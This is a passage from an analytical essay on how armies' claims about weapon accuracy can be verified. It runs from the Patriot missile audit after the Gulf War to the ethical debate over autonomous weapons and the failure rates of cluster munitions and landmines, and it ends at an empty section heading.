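After the 1991 Gulf War, investigators audited in detail a famous wartime figure, the success rate of the US Army's Patriot batteries against the modified Scud missiles that Iraq fired at Israel and Saudi Arabia. During the war, television viewers saw explosions in the sky, and officials announced near-perfect success. *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999) and the House Committee on Government Operations' *Performance of the Patriot Missile in the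 Gulf War* both show that the official rate then fell in stages.

| Date | Figure | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| During the war | 100% | Scuds destroyed, as officials claimed |
| March 1991 | 96% | Overall success |
| May 1991 | 69% | Overall success |
| April 1992 | 59% | Warheads destroyed, diverted or weakened |
| April 1992 | 52% | Warheads destroyed |
| April 1992 | 25% | Warheads destroyed, with the Army's "high confidence" |
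| September 1992 | 9% | Warheads destroyed, with strong evidence, according to GAO |

Patriot batteries engaged about 44 Scuds, so a 59% success rate means about 26 successes and a 9% rate means about four. Time's *Was Gulf War Hardware Oversold?* reports that in April 1992 the Army lowered its claimed success rate from more than 80% to 70% in Saudi Arabia, and from 50% to 40% in Israel.

The early figures relied partly on Patriot's own computer, which displayed a probable kill when an interceptor exploded about where the Scud should have been. But the fuse could set off the interceptor at up to six times the distance at which the blast was likely to destroy a warhead, and the computer would still record a kill. Most crews ran no data recorders, apparently because the Army worried that the recorders would make the system malfunction. Lewis and Postol (1993), in *Video evidence on the effectiveness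 of patriot during the 1991 gulf war*, put the number of digitally recorded engagements at three.

The Army also looked for damage on the ground. One laboratory report assumed that Patriot had destroyed a warhead unless someone found damage from it, although some units never looked. Only one engineer did fieldwork in Saudi Arabia, and he covered about a third of the engagements there. He arrived days or weeks after each impact, when people had often filled in the crater. In *Operation Desert Storm*, testimony to Congress for GAO, Davis (1992) adds that a photograph labelled as a disabled warhead showed a fuel tank. In several cases, crews had reported destroying more warheads than the number of missiles Iraq had launched. The officer who compiled those reports said he had never meant them to be used as an analysis of Patriot's performance.

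The scorers were not independent either. Most of the Army team came from the office that managed Patriot, and the team worked with Raytheon, the manufacturer. Raytheon had received $520,000 for its analysis by April 1992.

During the war, at least 45% of the 158 interceptors went after debris from Scuds that broke up as they fell, or after targets that didn't exist. A success rate per Scud hides these errors in choosing targets, because a battery could fire five interceptors at debris and still score a success with the sixth. On 26 January the batteries in Israel changed from automatic to semi-automatic mode. According to Lewis and Postol, this let them attack only the fastest-falling object, which was the warhead.

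### What the television pictures showed

Theodore Postol, a physicist at MIT, first challenged the Army using reports of damage in Israel, which was greater after the Patriots arrived than before. The difference could have been due to chance, but it was hard to reconcile with a 96% success rate. Postol and George Lewis then studied news footage of the interceptions.

News cameras took 30 frames a second, and a Scud high in the atmosphere could move about 70 metres between frames. An interceptor might explode at any moment in that gap, so the film couldn't distinguish a hit from a miss of 50 metres. It could still reveal large misses. Let J be the distance the Scud appears to travel in one frame, and N the distance from the Scud to the centre of the explosion, measured in units of J. Then:

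true miss distance ≥ J × (N − 1)

Lewis and Postol's threshold for calling an attempt a clear miss works out to a distance of at least 140 metres, whereas the interceptor had to explode within about 5 to 10 metres of a warhead to destroy it. Filming from an angle makes the distance look smaller than it was, so it can't make a near hit look like a large miss.

Of the 27 to 29 Patriot engagements that could be scored from video, 26 to 28 were scored as failures, and no warheads were found to have been destroyed. The Army's claimed 59% success rate allowed only 18 failures in all 44 engagements. The two results conflict even if Patriot succeeded in every unfilmed engagement, so it doesn't matter that the filmed ones weren't a random sample.

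Experts in industry, universities and government told GAO that the footage was too poor to show how many Scuds Patriot had hit (GAO, *Postol's Video Analysis*, 1992). The cameras were slow, the pictures had no depth, and editors might have joined clips from different engagements. GAO looked at some of the videos but did no technical review of them. Sullivan and colleagues, a panel set up by the American Physical Society, later reviewed the method and found most of the technical criticisms unconvincing, mainly because the misses were so large. One panel member was not sure that the bright object in the pictures was always the warhead. Stein, Kantelis and Zimmerman, two Raytheon engineers and an outside physicist, also published a rebuttal, *Response to Science & Global Security Article* (1999).

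GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992), based on the Army's files, found strong evidence that Patriot destroyed the warhead in about 9% of engagements, such as a recovered Scud with Patriot fragments or holes in it. Another 16% had weaker support, such as radar data showing that an interceptor came close. Patriot could have destroyed other warheads without leaving proof, so the 9% is not an estimate of its success rate. GAO concluded, in the report's title, that the data to settle the matter did not exist. But two very different methods failed to support the Army's figure, which is a strong reason to reject it.

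### Why that audit was possible

The Army did not control all the evidence. Warheads that got through exploded on the ground, and television crews filmed from hotel roofs. Israel had its own cameras and quickly sent teams to each impact site. Israeli officials later said that Patriot had stopped at most one Scud over their country.

Congress also wanted an answer. Its investigators read the classified files and published unclassified conclusions, and no one involved claimed to need a closed session to explain their findings. The Army had also given specific percentages, which critics could test much more easily than a statement that Patriot "performed well."

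Even so, the audit was incomplete, because the Army never released its score for each Scud and nobody could compare the scores with the film case by case. In 1994 the American Physical Society offered to combine the two sets of evidence, but the Pentagon declined, replying that another review would add little.

Lavender would be harder to audit, because footage of a strike can't show whether the man killed belonged to Hamas. Auditors of the Iran campaign could visit craters if Iran allowed it, but they would still need the American files to learn why each target was on the list.

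### Why armies keep failures secret

Armies have a good reason not to publish their weapons' failures, since an enemy can exploit them. Iraq's Scuds broke up accidentally, which confused the Patriot system. If the U.S. Army had announced this in January 1991, Iraq could have tried to make its missiles shed more debris.

But the same secrecy gives outsiders less reason to believe good results. Suppose an outsider thinks there is an even chance that a weapon chooses targets as well as soldiers do. The army would announce that it does 95% of the time if this were true, and 60% of the time if it were false, because nobody could contradict the claim. Hearing the announcement should then raise the outsider's confidence from 50% to only 61%, which is 95 ÷ (95 + 60). If the army made false claims only 5% of the time because inspectors would expose most of them, the announcement should raise confidence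 to 95%.

The need for secrecy also varies. An enemy could exploit a list of the disguises that fool a weapon, but would gain much less from learning that an independent body had tested the weapon. In March 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet needed the senior review for autonomous weapons. Officials later stopped answering such questions, and DefenseScoop notes that they gave no explicit reason.

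### Four ways to check secret figures

| Remedy | Who sees the evidence | When the public learns | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared inspectors | A few auditors | Soon, but only the conclusion | The army decides what to record |
| Parliamentary committees | Members and their staff | At a hearing or in a report | Officials can delay handing over files |
| Delayed release | Everyone | Years later | The weapon may have changed |
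| Allied cross-testing | Another army | Only if the allies agree | Allies may share a motive for silence |

Cleared inspectors seem the most useful for a weapon still in service, because they can examine its failures without publishing them. They need enough staff and independence from the programme. Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* that the Pentagon's office for responsible AI had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, and the cuts to the operational test office made matters worse. Independence from political pressure also matters. Egypt Independent reports, citing a source, that Pete Hegseth and the White House became upset with the Defense Intelligence Agency's leaders over an analysis that undercut President Trump's claims of effectiveness. The agency's director later lost his job.

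Inspectors also can't recover data that nobody collected. Sullivan and colleagues therefore suggest sending technical staff into combat with new weapons. These staff would be separate from the crews, and their main job would be to record how the weapons perform.

Committees can question officials in public, and party rivalry can make them more thorough. In 1992 the Democratic chairman investigated the Army's claims, while the senior Republican asked GAO to examine Postol's claims. But a committee needs the files to check a claim. Members of Congress have known about the Minab report for months, and it still hasn't been published.

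Delayed release helps to correct the historical record. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1997), a declassified review published six years after the war, found that manufacturers and officials had often overstated what stealth aircraft, cruise missiles and guided bombs achieved, or made claims that nobody could verify. By then the Army had modified Patriot, so its 1991 record was no longer a good guide to its current performance. Governments could set shorter delays suited to each kind of data. They might safely release the number of mistaken attacks within months, but withhold the images that fooled the software until an update had fixed the fault.

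An ally can collect evidence that the weapon's owner missed or would rather not collect. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) describes a software fault that made Patriot's tracking less accurate the longer it ran. Israel sent the U.S. Army data showing this loss of accuracy, but the Army did not act on it in time. Two weeks after Israel's warning, a battery at Dhahran that had been running continuously for more than 100 hours failed to track a Scud, which hit an American barracks.

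Allies can also test each other's weapons before a war, each using labelled recordings that the other has never seen. They would first have to agree on how to score the results. In 1991 Israel counted any explosion on the ground as a failure, while the US Army could count a Patriot engagement as a success if the Scud's warhead exploded outside the area that Patriot was defending.

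## Whether an objection that cannot be answered in practice is permanent

Suppose someone objects only to the mistakes autonomous weapons make, and accepts that a good enough weapon would be acceptable. After looking at what testers can and cannot establish, this objector might argue as follows:

1. An army may let a weapon choose targets only if someone has shown that it is at least as discriminating as the people who would otherwise choose them.
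2. In the conditions that matter most, such as a town where the enemy uses disguises, nobody can show this.
3. So no army may use autonomous weapons in those conditions.
4. Better technology will not remove the obstacles to showing it.
5. So the ban is permanent in effect.

The argument starts from facts about performance, but its conclusion is very close to a ban on principle. The difference is that evidence could still defeat it. If a complete and trustworthy record gave the true identity of everyone a weapon had ever assessed, and showed no mistaken attacks, step 2 would be false for that weapon and the objector would have to withdraw the objection to it.

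In *Robots and Respect*, Sparrow builds on the philosopher Thomas Nagel's idea that whatever we intentionally do to other people, even in war, we must do to them as persons. Sparrow argues that this relation is missing when a machine launches the attack. *Robots and Respect: A Response to Robert Sparrow* (2016) denies that autonomous weapons differ from accepted weapons in this way, but no weapons trial could settle that dispute.

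The five-step argument is also narrower, because it applies only where verification fails. In *A Reply to the Critics*, the lawyer Michael Schmitt accuses Human Rights Watch of blurring the difference between a weapon that is unlawful in itself and an unlawful use of a lawful weapon. If nobody can verify a weapon's performance in towns, that is at most a reason not to use it there.

### Being as good and having shown it

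Step 1 requires both that the weapon choose targets as well as soldiers do and that someone has shown this. A weapon could meet the first requirement but not the second.

Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots’ Killings*, defend the use of autonomous weapons under certain conditions, but one of their examples supports the duty to show that a weapon chooses targets well enough before it is used. It is negligent to give a learner the keys to a car and let them drive alone, and a driving test establishes when the learner is ready. The learner might already drive as well as anyone, but whoever hands over the keys without knowing this still risks other people's lives. A commander who fields an untested weapon takes the same kind of risk, even if the weapon happens to be excellent.

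It is less clear how much evidence the duty requires. A driving test is short, and some people who pass it later crash. Step 1 requires verification, which takes far more evidence than a driving test provides. Article 36 requires a state only to "determine" whether a new weapon's use would be unlawful, and the state can do this in private and without testing any soldiers.

In *The Problem with Killer Robots*, Wood reads the article more strictly. On this reading, states must demonstrate that lethal autonomous weapons comply with the law, and the weapons are illegal at least until enough research and testing has been done. Wood wants states to show something different from step 1, although the two sound similar. Wood grants supporters' claims that a robot can aim better than a soldier and take risks to get a clean shot. Such a robot could disable enemy soldiers by shooting them in the legs,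 so killing them would cause unnecessary suffering, which the law forbids. A state that wants a lethal version must therefore show that killing brings a real military advantage and that the robot couldn't leave the decision to kill to a human operator.

A weapon could pass on both counts and still mistake farmers for soldiers. Wood's argument supports requiring evidence before use, but it doesn't make parity with humans the test. It doesn't support a permanent ban either, because Wood thinks states could do the research.

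### Who has to prove what

A burden of proof determines which side loses when the evidence is inconclusive. Zajac (2024), in *Burden of Proof in the Autonomous Weapons Debate*, argues that this debate needs one because it is deadlocked and armies will still either field the weapons or not. On compliance with the law of war, Zajac puts the burden on "permissivists", who oppose a universal ban.

That burden is heavy for any particular weapon, which must pass rigorous tests that reproduce the conditions and manner of its intended use. Zajac, a permissivist, suspects that many designs based on machine learning will fail, and that all of them might for a while. Manufacturers and armies may then press for lower requirements, and Zajac thinks resisting this pressure may be the most important task for ethicists in the field.

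One plausible example is enough to show that an autonomous weapon could comply with the law. Zajac's example is an uncrewed fighter that attacks only aircraft, and only inside airspace closed to civilian traffic, where everyone flying is a combatant. Aircrew can't surrender in modern long-range air combat, so they can leave the fight only by bailing out. As long as the fighter stays in its zone and attacks only aircraft that aren't friendly, Zajac sees no conceivable reason to expect it to break the law.

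This refutes the claim that no autonomous weapon could ever comply. It doesn't show that any actual fighter would, and it depends on the airspace really being closed. An airliner full of civilians could stray into the zone, so the fighter has to be able to recognise it or rely on someone else to keep it out. Friendly aircraft will also be in the zone, and in 2003 a Patriot system misclassified one as a missile. Shooting down a friendly aircraft may not violate the rule of distinction, but it is a targeting error, so a test of parity would have to count it.

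The example is also hard to extend to other targets. Sparrow agrees that machines may be able to tell military from civilian objects reliably in restricted settings, but points out that this doesn't help them recognise an enemy who is out of the fight. A warship that has lost its guns, or needs every sailor to keep it afloat, may look the same on radar as one that can still attack.

Simpson and Müller are more optimistic. Besides air combat, they list fighting underwater, in space and in almost uninhabited places. In 2015 they also thought robots might, within a decade, pick out armoured vehicles crossing into eastern Ukraine, or pick-up trucks with mounted machine guns in Syria. The Syrian case is much harder than the closed airspace, where the army removes the civilians beforehand, so the machine hardly needs to recognise them. On a Syrian road it has to tell a gun from a length of pipe,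 and only tests can show how often it gets that right.

Zajac's counterexample therefore doesn't refute steps 1 to 3 for towns and farmland. But steps 4 and 5 add the claim that nobody will ever be able to supply the proof there, and it seems fair to ask the objector to support it. While discussing objections that don't rest on the law of war, Zajac gives a reason to be strict about this. People who propose a ban are asking governments under threat, such as Ukraine's or Taiwan's, to give up a possible means of protecting their citizens, so they owe those governments a strong argument.

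### Soldiers are not certified either

A common reply to step 1 is that nobody asks soldiers for such proof. Heller argues in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* that critics compare machines with an imaginary soldier who sees accurately, reasons well and isn't swayed by anger or fear.

Trabucco and Heller describe a case in Afghanistan in which a group of women and girls were cutting grass with sickles in an area where American troops had been attacked before. They had taken off their headscarves to carry the grass. American soldiers mistook them for men and the sickles for guns, and opened fire, killing one and injuring four. Psychologists have found in experiments that people holding a gun become more likely to see guns in other people's hands, which may partly explain the mistake.

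No army has to show in advance how often its soldiers will make this mistake. If nobody could choose targets without proof of accuracy, soldiers couldn't fight in towns either. Step 1 avoids that result only because it makes soldiers the standard of comparison, so they meet it automatically. Defenders of Step 1 need to explain why only autonomous weapons require proof.

One explanation is that a flaw in a weapon's software affects every copy. This is a good reason to ask for more evidence about the weapon, but not for an impossible amount.

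Another explanation is that a court can try a soldier. Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, argues that targeting mistakes by autonomous weapons will inevitably leave gaps in accountability. If so, proof beforehand has to partly replace the punishment that soldiers can face. Simpson and Müller disagree with Bo about the gap. They think officers and politicians who send out a robot that isn't competent to choose targets are responsible for the killings, just as militia commanders are when they arm children.

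Schwarz and Renic (2025) argue in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* that supporters of autonomous weapons must take machines as they are, just as Heller says critics must take soldiers as they are. They call the belief that machines will one day behave better than soldiers in battle "an article of faith". They point out that Heller examines soldiers with decades of psychological research but relies on manufacturers for evidence about machines. One figure, 94.78% accuracy in recognising objects, comes from a company's material. Another, "nearly 95%", comes from a promotional video for a device that detects concealed weapons in places like shopping malls and hotels.

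Schwarz and Renic are right that neither figure measures how often a weapon would attack the wrong person, but this doesn't show that soldiers choose targets better. They expect autonomous weapons to make war less humane because of known weaknesses in the technology, such as poor training data and software that fails in unfamiliar conditions. Those weaknesses are real, but they don't establish an error rate for the weapons or for soldiers, and the records needed to calculate either rate are missing.

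Heller doesn't reject step 1. He adopts Cummings' certification proposal, though he asks only that the weapon do at least as well as human soldiers. He thinks people can judge this better beforehand, when they are safe and have time to think, than an operator can during an attack. That seems right, but officials still need evidence to base their judgement on. So Heller's disagreement with the objector must be over step 2.

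He also shows that the "human alternative" in step 1 may be worse than it sounds. Operators supervising a machine tend to accept its suggestions, and he cites research that found neither expertise nor warnings eliminated this tendency. Warnings can also make operators distrust a machine that is right. If step 1 stops a weapon from firing on its own, an army may use the same software with a tired operator approving each attack, and nobody has verified that combination either.

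### A tolerance level that nobody can check

Simpson and Müller ask how reliable an autonomous weapon has to be, using the engineering concept of a tolerance level. This is the degree of reliability a system must achieve given its value, its cost and who suffers if it fails. A bridge might need to carry five-tonne vehicles for a hundred years but not need to survive a flood that comes once in three centuries. A "strict" tolerance level allows no failures.

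They argue that the level for weapons need not be strict, but must meet two conditions. Civilians must face a lower risk of unjust death from a force with autonomous weapons than they would from an all-human force, and that risk must be as low as is technologically feasible.

Meeting the first condition reduces the total harm, but the harm also has to be fairly distributed. Simpson and Müller explain this with four policies for a population of 20 million, each of whom starts with a 1 in 500,000 risk of dying, so that 40 deaths are expected:

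| Policy | Effect on individual risk | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| E | Falls to 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| F | Falls to 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, rises to 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
| G | Disappears for 10 million people, falls to 1 in 1 million for the rest | 10 |
| H | Falls to 1 in 2 million for everyone | 10 |

F saves more lives than E, but it puts a million people in greater danger to benefit the others. G is also unequal, but it leaves nobody worse off. H would be fairer still, but it isn't possible with autonomous weapons, because the attacking army's soldiers stay out of danger while civilians remain exposed. Simpson and Müller think such weapons can resemble G, as long as they also reduce the risk to civilians.

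But a good average could conceal something like F. The weapon whose only mistake is to attack tractors towing irrigation pipes had a winter error rate of 0.1%. Soldiers who wrongly attack 2% of civilian vehicles of every kind would make twenty times as many mistakes. Yet replacing those soldiers with the weapon would raise the tractor driver's chance of being attacked in an encounter from 2% to 100%. To show that the weapon is fair, a tester would have to check the risk to each group that it might treat differently.

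Simpson and Müller also compare the weapon to a dam upstream of a village. The dam might collapse, but the villagers gain if it makes them less likely to drown overall. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the council that builds the dam didn't cause the floods, whereas the attacking army decides whether to send soldiers at all, not just whether to send robots. Sparrow makes a similar point about consent. Civilians might say they would rather face autonomous weapons than badly trained 19-year-olds with guns, but they are choosing between two threats from the same army. Their answer is some evidence about which threat is smaller, but it isn't consent to either.

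What follows is much less clear when nobody knows whether a weapon meets its tolerance level. Simpson and Müller give the example of mefloquine, a malaria drug that makes some patients hallucinate. If the permitted rate is one patient in 1,000, only figures from many patients can show whether the drug is within it. Similarly, a single mistaken killing doesn't show whether a weapon is within its permitted rate. Simpson and Müller hold that if the weapon is good enough and everyone has used it properly, nobody may be to blame for the few mistaken killings that remain. Without the figures, an investigator couldn't tell a victim's family whether the death was that kind of accident or the result of a weapon that nobody should have fielded.

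They conclude that governments must license autonomous weapons only after thorough testing and inspection or, in their words, "Regulate; don't ban". They don't discuss what a regulator should do if thorough testing leaves the answer unknown. But they hold that authorities who fail to regulate are to blame for deaths that a proper standard would have prevented, and a licence based on a guess seems little better than no regulation. In those settings, then, their defence of autonomous weapons leads to the same conclusion as step 3, but only while the evidence is missing.

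### Three rules for acting without proof

An army still has to act in the meantime. Suppose its soldiers wrongly attack 20 of every 1,000 civilian vehicles they encounter. The army estimates that a new weapon has an 80% chance of being sound and a 20% chance of having a hidden flaw. A sound weapon would wrongly attack 10 of every 1,000, and a flawed one would wrongly attack 50. The war will last two more months, with 1,000 such encounters a month. If the army fields the weapon, it will send the soldiers elsewhere and won't get them back before the war ends.

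A military could field the weapon now or keep using soldiers. It could also use soldiers for the first month while the weapon monitors the same vehicles with its gun disconnected, and then choose between them.

| Plan | Expected mistaken attacks | Mistaken attacks if the weapon is flawed |
|---|---|---|
| Field the weapon for both months | 36 | 100 |
| Use soldiers for both months | 40 | 40 |
| Watch first, and watching reveals any flaw | 32 | 40 |
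| Watch first, watching reveals nothing, then field the weapon | 38 | 70 |

The expected-harm rule picks the plan with the lowest expected number of mistaken attacks. If the army can't learn anything by watching, that plan is to field the weapon at once. Sparrow points out that Arkin's case for autonomous weapons relies on this kind of reasoning, in which only the eventual number of civilian casualties matters. The choice also depends heavily on the estimated chance of a flaw. If that chance were above 25%, soldiers would do better, and an army and its critics could easily disagree about whether it is 20% or 30%.

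A strict precaution rule would keep the soldiers until someone had ruled out the flaw. That avoids the 100 mistaken attacks but accepts four more mistaken attacks in expectation. Step 1 is such a rule. The philosopher James Lenman's version, which Simpson and Müller use, is milder. It requires people who impose a risk to take all reasonable precautions and be able to justify the risk to each person who bears it. If every driver faces the same odds, replacing the soldiers lowers each driver's expected risk from 20 in 1,000 to 18, and the army could perhaps justify that to all of them. If the flaw would affect only tractors, the army would struggle to justify the risk to tractor drivers.

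The third rule is to keep options open by preferring a plan that the army can still change when it learns more, which here means watching first. Trabucco and Heller reason similarly when they argue that the mere possibility of better machines justifies research instead of a ban. Their reasoning works for research, but fielding a weapon can also close off options. Simpson and Müller note that people find it easier to forgo a future gain than to give up something they already have, so an army that relies on a weapon may find it hard to give up.

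Watching first also has the lowest expected harm, provided it reveals the flaw. If it reveals nothing, the army should expect two more mistaken attacks than if it had fielded the weapon at once. So someone who believes that proof will never come has to defend the ban as strict precaution rather than as a way of waiting for evidence, and accept that, for as long as it lasts, it may cause more civilian deaths than it prevents.

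### Whether the obstacles are permanent

According to step 4, better technology won't remove the obstacles to verification. Several of them aren't technical, such as secrecy and the lack of any duty to compare weapons with soldiers, and governments could remove these without new technology.

Better technology would help with some of the other obstacles to verification. For example, it would take far fewer trials to show that a weapon chooses targets better than soldiers do if it were far better than if it were only slightly better.

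Predictions that something cannot be verified may turn out wrong. In 2016, the mileage that Kalra and Paddock calculated was needed to show that self-driving cars are safe looked unattainable, but ten years later Waymo's cars had driven far enough to show a large reduction in injuries, though not yet in deaths. The comparison with weapons is limited, because no enemy was trying to fool Waymo's cars.

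The enemy's ability to invent new tactics looks like the most permanent obstacle. A tester can't try a disguise that nobody has invented, and no improvement in the weapon will change that. Some facts about people may also remain impossible to establish, such as whether a man on a phone is reporting troop movements or talking to his wife. Very rare errors will always take a great many trials to measure.

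Soldiers also face new disguises and ambiguous phone calls, and nobody can put an upper limit on their mistakes either. So the permanent part of the problem is narrower than step 4 suggests, namely that nobody can guarantee that a weapon which matches soldiers today will still match them against future deceptions. Trabucco and Heller expect software to improve while the limits of human judgement persist, which would make such a guarantee less important. Schwarz and Renic reply that better data and hardware may solve some computer vision problems but perhaps not others. Neither forecast is certain enough to show that the objection is permanent.

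### A standard that no weapon could meet

Sparrow suggests that the right standard is arguably perfection rather than parity with humans. A soldier who deliberately or negligently kills two civilians for every ten enemy fighters can't excuse it by pointing out that others kill three. Although armies seldom achieve perfect compliance, he argues that we can reasonably expect it from people because any soldier could refrain from such killings. An army that fields a machine it expects to break the rules has no similar defence, unless the number of casualties is all that matters.

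The argument is persuasive about deliberate and negligent killing, but less so about honest mistakes, which even careful soldiers make. A commander who sends a thousand soldiers into a town also knows that some of them will shoot the wrong person, and few people think this alone makes the order wrong. Simpson and Müller's answer seems better. They argue that armies must use a weapon that never attacks the wrong target if engineers can build one, and otherwise may use the best feasible weapon, provided it puts civilians at less risk than soldiers would.

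Zajac adds that any ethical test for autonomous weapons should also be applicable to every other kind of weapon. By that standard, it would be unfair to require proof that no future disguise could defeat an autonomous weapon without requiring the same of the artillery crew or drone pilot who would otherwise attack the same street.

A standard can be fair even if nothing has passed it yet. A regulator may reject every drug proposed for a disease if each does more harm than good, but a drug that worked would pass. If step 1 demands evidence that nobody could collect, a weapon that never made a mistake would fail along with one that attacked every bus, and manufacturers would gain nothing by making their weapons safer.

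Anyone who insists on that much evidence should say that the ban is meant to be permanent, and defend it as a refusal to impose a danger that nobody can measure. A critic whose real objection is to mistakes could instead say in advance what would change their mind. They might accept a weapon that made fewer mistaken attacks than trained crews when both faced the same twenty disguises, chosen by an independent team and kept secret until the trial.

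## What to decide when the evidence falls short

A government that has some evidence about an autonomous weapon, but no proof, can refuse it, approve it for narrow conditions, or field it in stages and monitor the results. Refusal protects people from the weapon's hidden flaws but leaves them exposed to soldiers' mistakes. Narrow approval relies on limits that others can check, such as airspace closed to civilian traffic, but the weapon may then do only a small part of what the army wanted. Staged fielding provides some of the missing evidence, but only by using the weapon in real attacks.

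Armed forces already field equipment on partial evidence. In 2025 the US Navy replaced its minesweepers in Bahrain with ships carrying new mine-hunting equipment. According to Military Times' *The US has counter-mine ships homeported in the Middle East* (2026), the Pentagon's test office had too little data to tell whether these ships were effective. Staged fielding is stricter because someone decides beforehand how many mistakes would end the deployment.

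### The M85 bomblet

The closest precedent is the cluster munition, a much simpler weapon. It is a shell, rocket or bomb that opens in the air and scatters small explosives, called bomblets, over a wide area. Bomblets that fail to explode can kill someone years later. In 2007, when governments were negotiating a ban, some wanted to exempt bomblets that failed less than 1% of the time. The Israeli M85 became the symbol of this proposal. It was designed to explode on impact, and if it didn't, a burning delay was meant to set it off a few seconds later.

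*M85* (King, Dullum and Østern, 2007) compares the claims about the bomblet of that name with its record in combat. King was a bomb-disposal expert, Dullum was a Norwegian defence scientist, and Østern was an adviser at Norwegian People's Aid, a charity that clears mines and opposes cluster munitions.

| Where the figure comes from | M85 bomblets that failed |
|---|---|
| Manufacturer, counting only "hazardous" duds | 0.06% |
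| British planning assumption, Iraq, 2003 | 0.74% |
| Norwegian trials, 2006 | 1.11% |
| Trials of British stock in Norway, 2005 | 2.3% |
| A bomb-disposal expert's recollection of Iraq | 4–8% |
| Three sites in Lebanon after the 2006 war | 9.6%, 11.5% and 12.2% |

At each Lebanese site, searchers counted the duds and used the empty shells and base parts to work out how many shells had opened. They found at least 19 duds from at most 196 bomblets at one site, 17 from 147 at another and 6 from 49 at the third. These counts leave out shells that failed to open properly, which would have doubled the third site's rate to 25%.

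The searchers went only to places where someone had reported duds, so the average for all M85 strikes may have been lower. At another site, a different clearance group estimated 1.5% to 3% after a quick search, though it expected to find more duds. But the choice of sites can't make the 1% claim plausible, because if each bomblet independently had a 1% chance of failing, only about one shell in 100,000 would leave six or more duds.

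The Norwegian trials were unusually thorough, but they couldn't settle whether the M85 met Norway's limit of 1%. Of 9,408 bomblets, 104 failed, which puts the true failure rate in those conditions between about 0.9% and 1.3%. Norway had announced that the limit would apply in any climate and on any terrain, but all the bomblets landed on a field of hard sand and gravel. Nearly all of them exploded on impact, so only 35 depended on the self-destruct device, and nine of those devices failed. On soft ground or in thick vegetation, many more bomblets would have depended on the device.

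The manufacturer's 0.06% dud rate includes only armed duds, on the theory that unarmed ones are harmless. Norwegian researchers put 93 unarmed M85 duds in cement mixers to imitate rough handling, and 18 exploded. The maker of an autonomous weapon could lower its reported error rate in the same way, by leaving out mistakes it considers harmless.

### A ban without a failure rate

ICRC's *Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2008), which governments adopted in May 2008, bans the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of cluster munitions. It exempts munitions based on their design rather than a maximum failure rate. An exempt munition must contain fewer than ten submunitions. Each submunition must weigh more than four kilograms, be designed to detect and engage a single target, and have electronic mechanisms to destroy and deactivate itself. The M85 shells used in Lebanon would not have qualified,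 because each held 49 bomblets that weighed 292 grams apiece and exploded wherever they landed.

King and colleagues had warned that nobody could accurately check whether a munition met a 1% limit on duds. Anyone with a sample can check most of the features the treaty requires for an exemption by counting, weighing and opening the bomblets. Duds were only one reason for the ban. The exemption is also meant to avoid "indiscriminate area effects", which bomblets would cause even if none failed.

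The exemption covers submunitions that detect and engage a target by themselves, which makes them autonomous weapons. The treaty requires only that engineers design them to do this, not that anyone measure how often they pick the right target. King and colleagues note that firing enough of these advanced munitions to establish their reliability would be prohibitively expensive. The treaty therefore replaced an unverifiable claim about duds with design rules, but left a claim about target selection unchecked.

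The ban on cluster munitions has held fairly well among its members. Handicap International's *Wichtigste Erkenntnisse Streubomben-Monitor 2026* (2026) counts 112 member states and no reports that any of them has used the weapons since 2008. Only Lithuania has withdrawn, on 6 March 2025. Norwegian People's Aid reissued the M85 study in response to claims, such as the one in Lithuania's notification, that newer self-destruct mechanisms "minimize humanitarian concerns". Its *Notice of Re-Release* (2025) argues that no new cluster munition meaningfully alters the study's conclusions.

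The United States never joined the Convention on Cluster Munitions, and it still relies on the 1% figure. *Statement on Cluster Munitions* (Welch, 2026) says that American law prohibits the sale or transfer of cluster munitions that fail more than 1% of the time. The Intercept's *Pentagon Inks Massive $200 Million Deal to Buy Controversial Cluster Weapons* (2026) reports that the Pentagon is buying a new Israeli-made shell, the XM1208, designed to stay below that rate. The Army says the shell has passed all required tests, but there are no public data on how often it fails in combat. It might do much better than the M85, but outsiders are being asked to accept the same kind of claim about it, based on the same kind of evidence.

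### Self-destructing mines

Supporters of self-destructing landmines make even stronger claims. In 2020 the Pentagon put the chance that an American mine would stay active past its set time at six in a million. Proving that by trials alone would require testing about 500,000 mines without a failure. The claim is more plausible than the one for the M85, because these mines also stop working when their batteries run down. The M85's backup used the same detonator as its main fuze, so one faulty part could disable both.

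Combat records don't settle the matter. A 2002 GAO audit concluded that the effect of using such mines in the 1991 Gulf War was unknown. The Department of Defense complained that a draft of the audit confused mines with unexploded submunitions, which made mines seem to fail more often than they did. Deminers have since reported clearing some self-destructing American mines, according to Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *United States*, but nobody can calculate a failure rate from those finds without knowing how many mines were laid and how many were searched for.

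Unlike the cluster munitions treaty, the international protocol on mines sets numerical limits. At most one in ten remotely delivered anti-personnel mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days, and at most one in 1,000 may still work after 120 days. A state could check the second limit by testing 2,995 mines and finding none still working after 120 days, but the protocol doesn't require it to show anyone the results. In December 2025 the Pentagon loosened its restrictions on anti-personnel mines, according to Human Rights Watch's *US* (2026). The new policy still requires remotely delivered mines to have self-destruct and self-deactivation features that comply with the protocol.

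### How far the comparison goes

An autonomous weapon could repeat the M85's history if its trials were too easy to test its safeguards properly. Its errors would be harder to discover than the M85's. Duds stay where they fell, so outsiders can count them a year later, but a burned-out truck may not show whether it was a lawful target. An enemy would also look for ways to fool an autonomous weapon, whereas a fuze can fail just because it lands on soft ground.

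A ban by design features would also be harder to enforce. An inspector can weigh a bomblet but can't tell from the outside which software a drone carries. Physical limits, such as a short-lived battery or a small warhead, are easier to check. They would restrict how far the weapon could search and how much damage it could do, but wouldn't affect how well it chose targets.

Other differences favour autonomous weapons. Engineers can correct software after a mistake, and a weapon that errs 1% of the time may spare civilians if it replaces soldiers who err 2% of the time, a comparison nobody was making for cluster munitions. The objection to those was largely about scale, since even a 1% failure rate would have left about 40,000 duds in southern Lebanon. A weapon that attacks one target at a time avoids this problem only while armies use it sparingly. Ukraine reported about 820,000 drone hits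 for 2025, and at that scale a 1% error rate would mean about 8,200 mistaken attacks a year.

### When to withdraw a weapon

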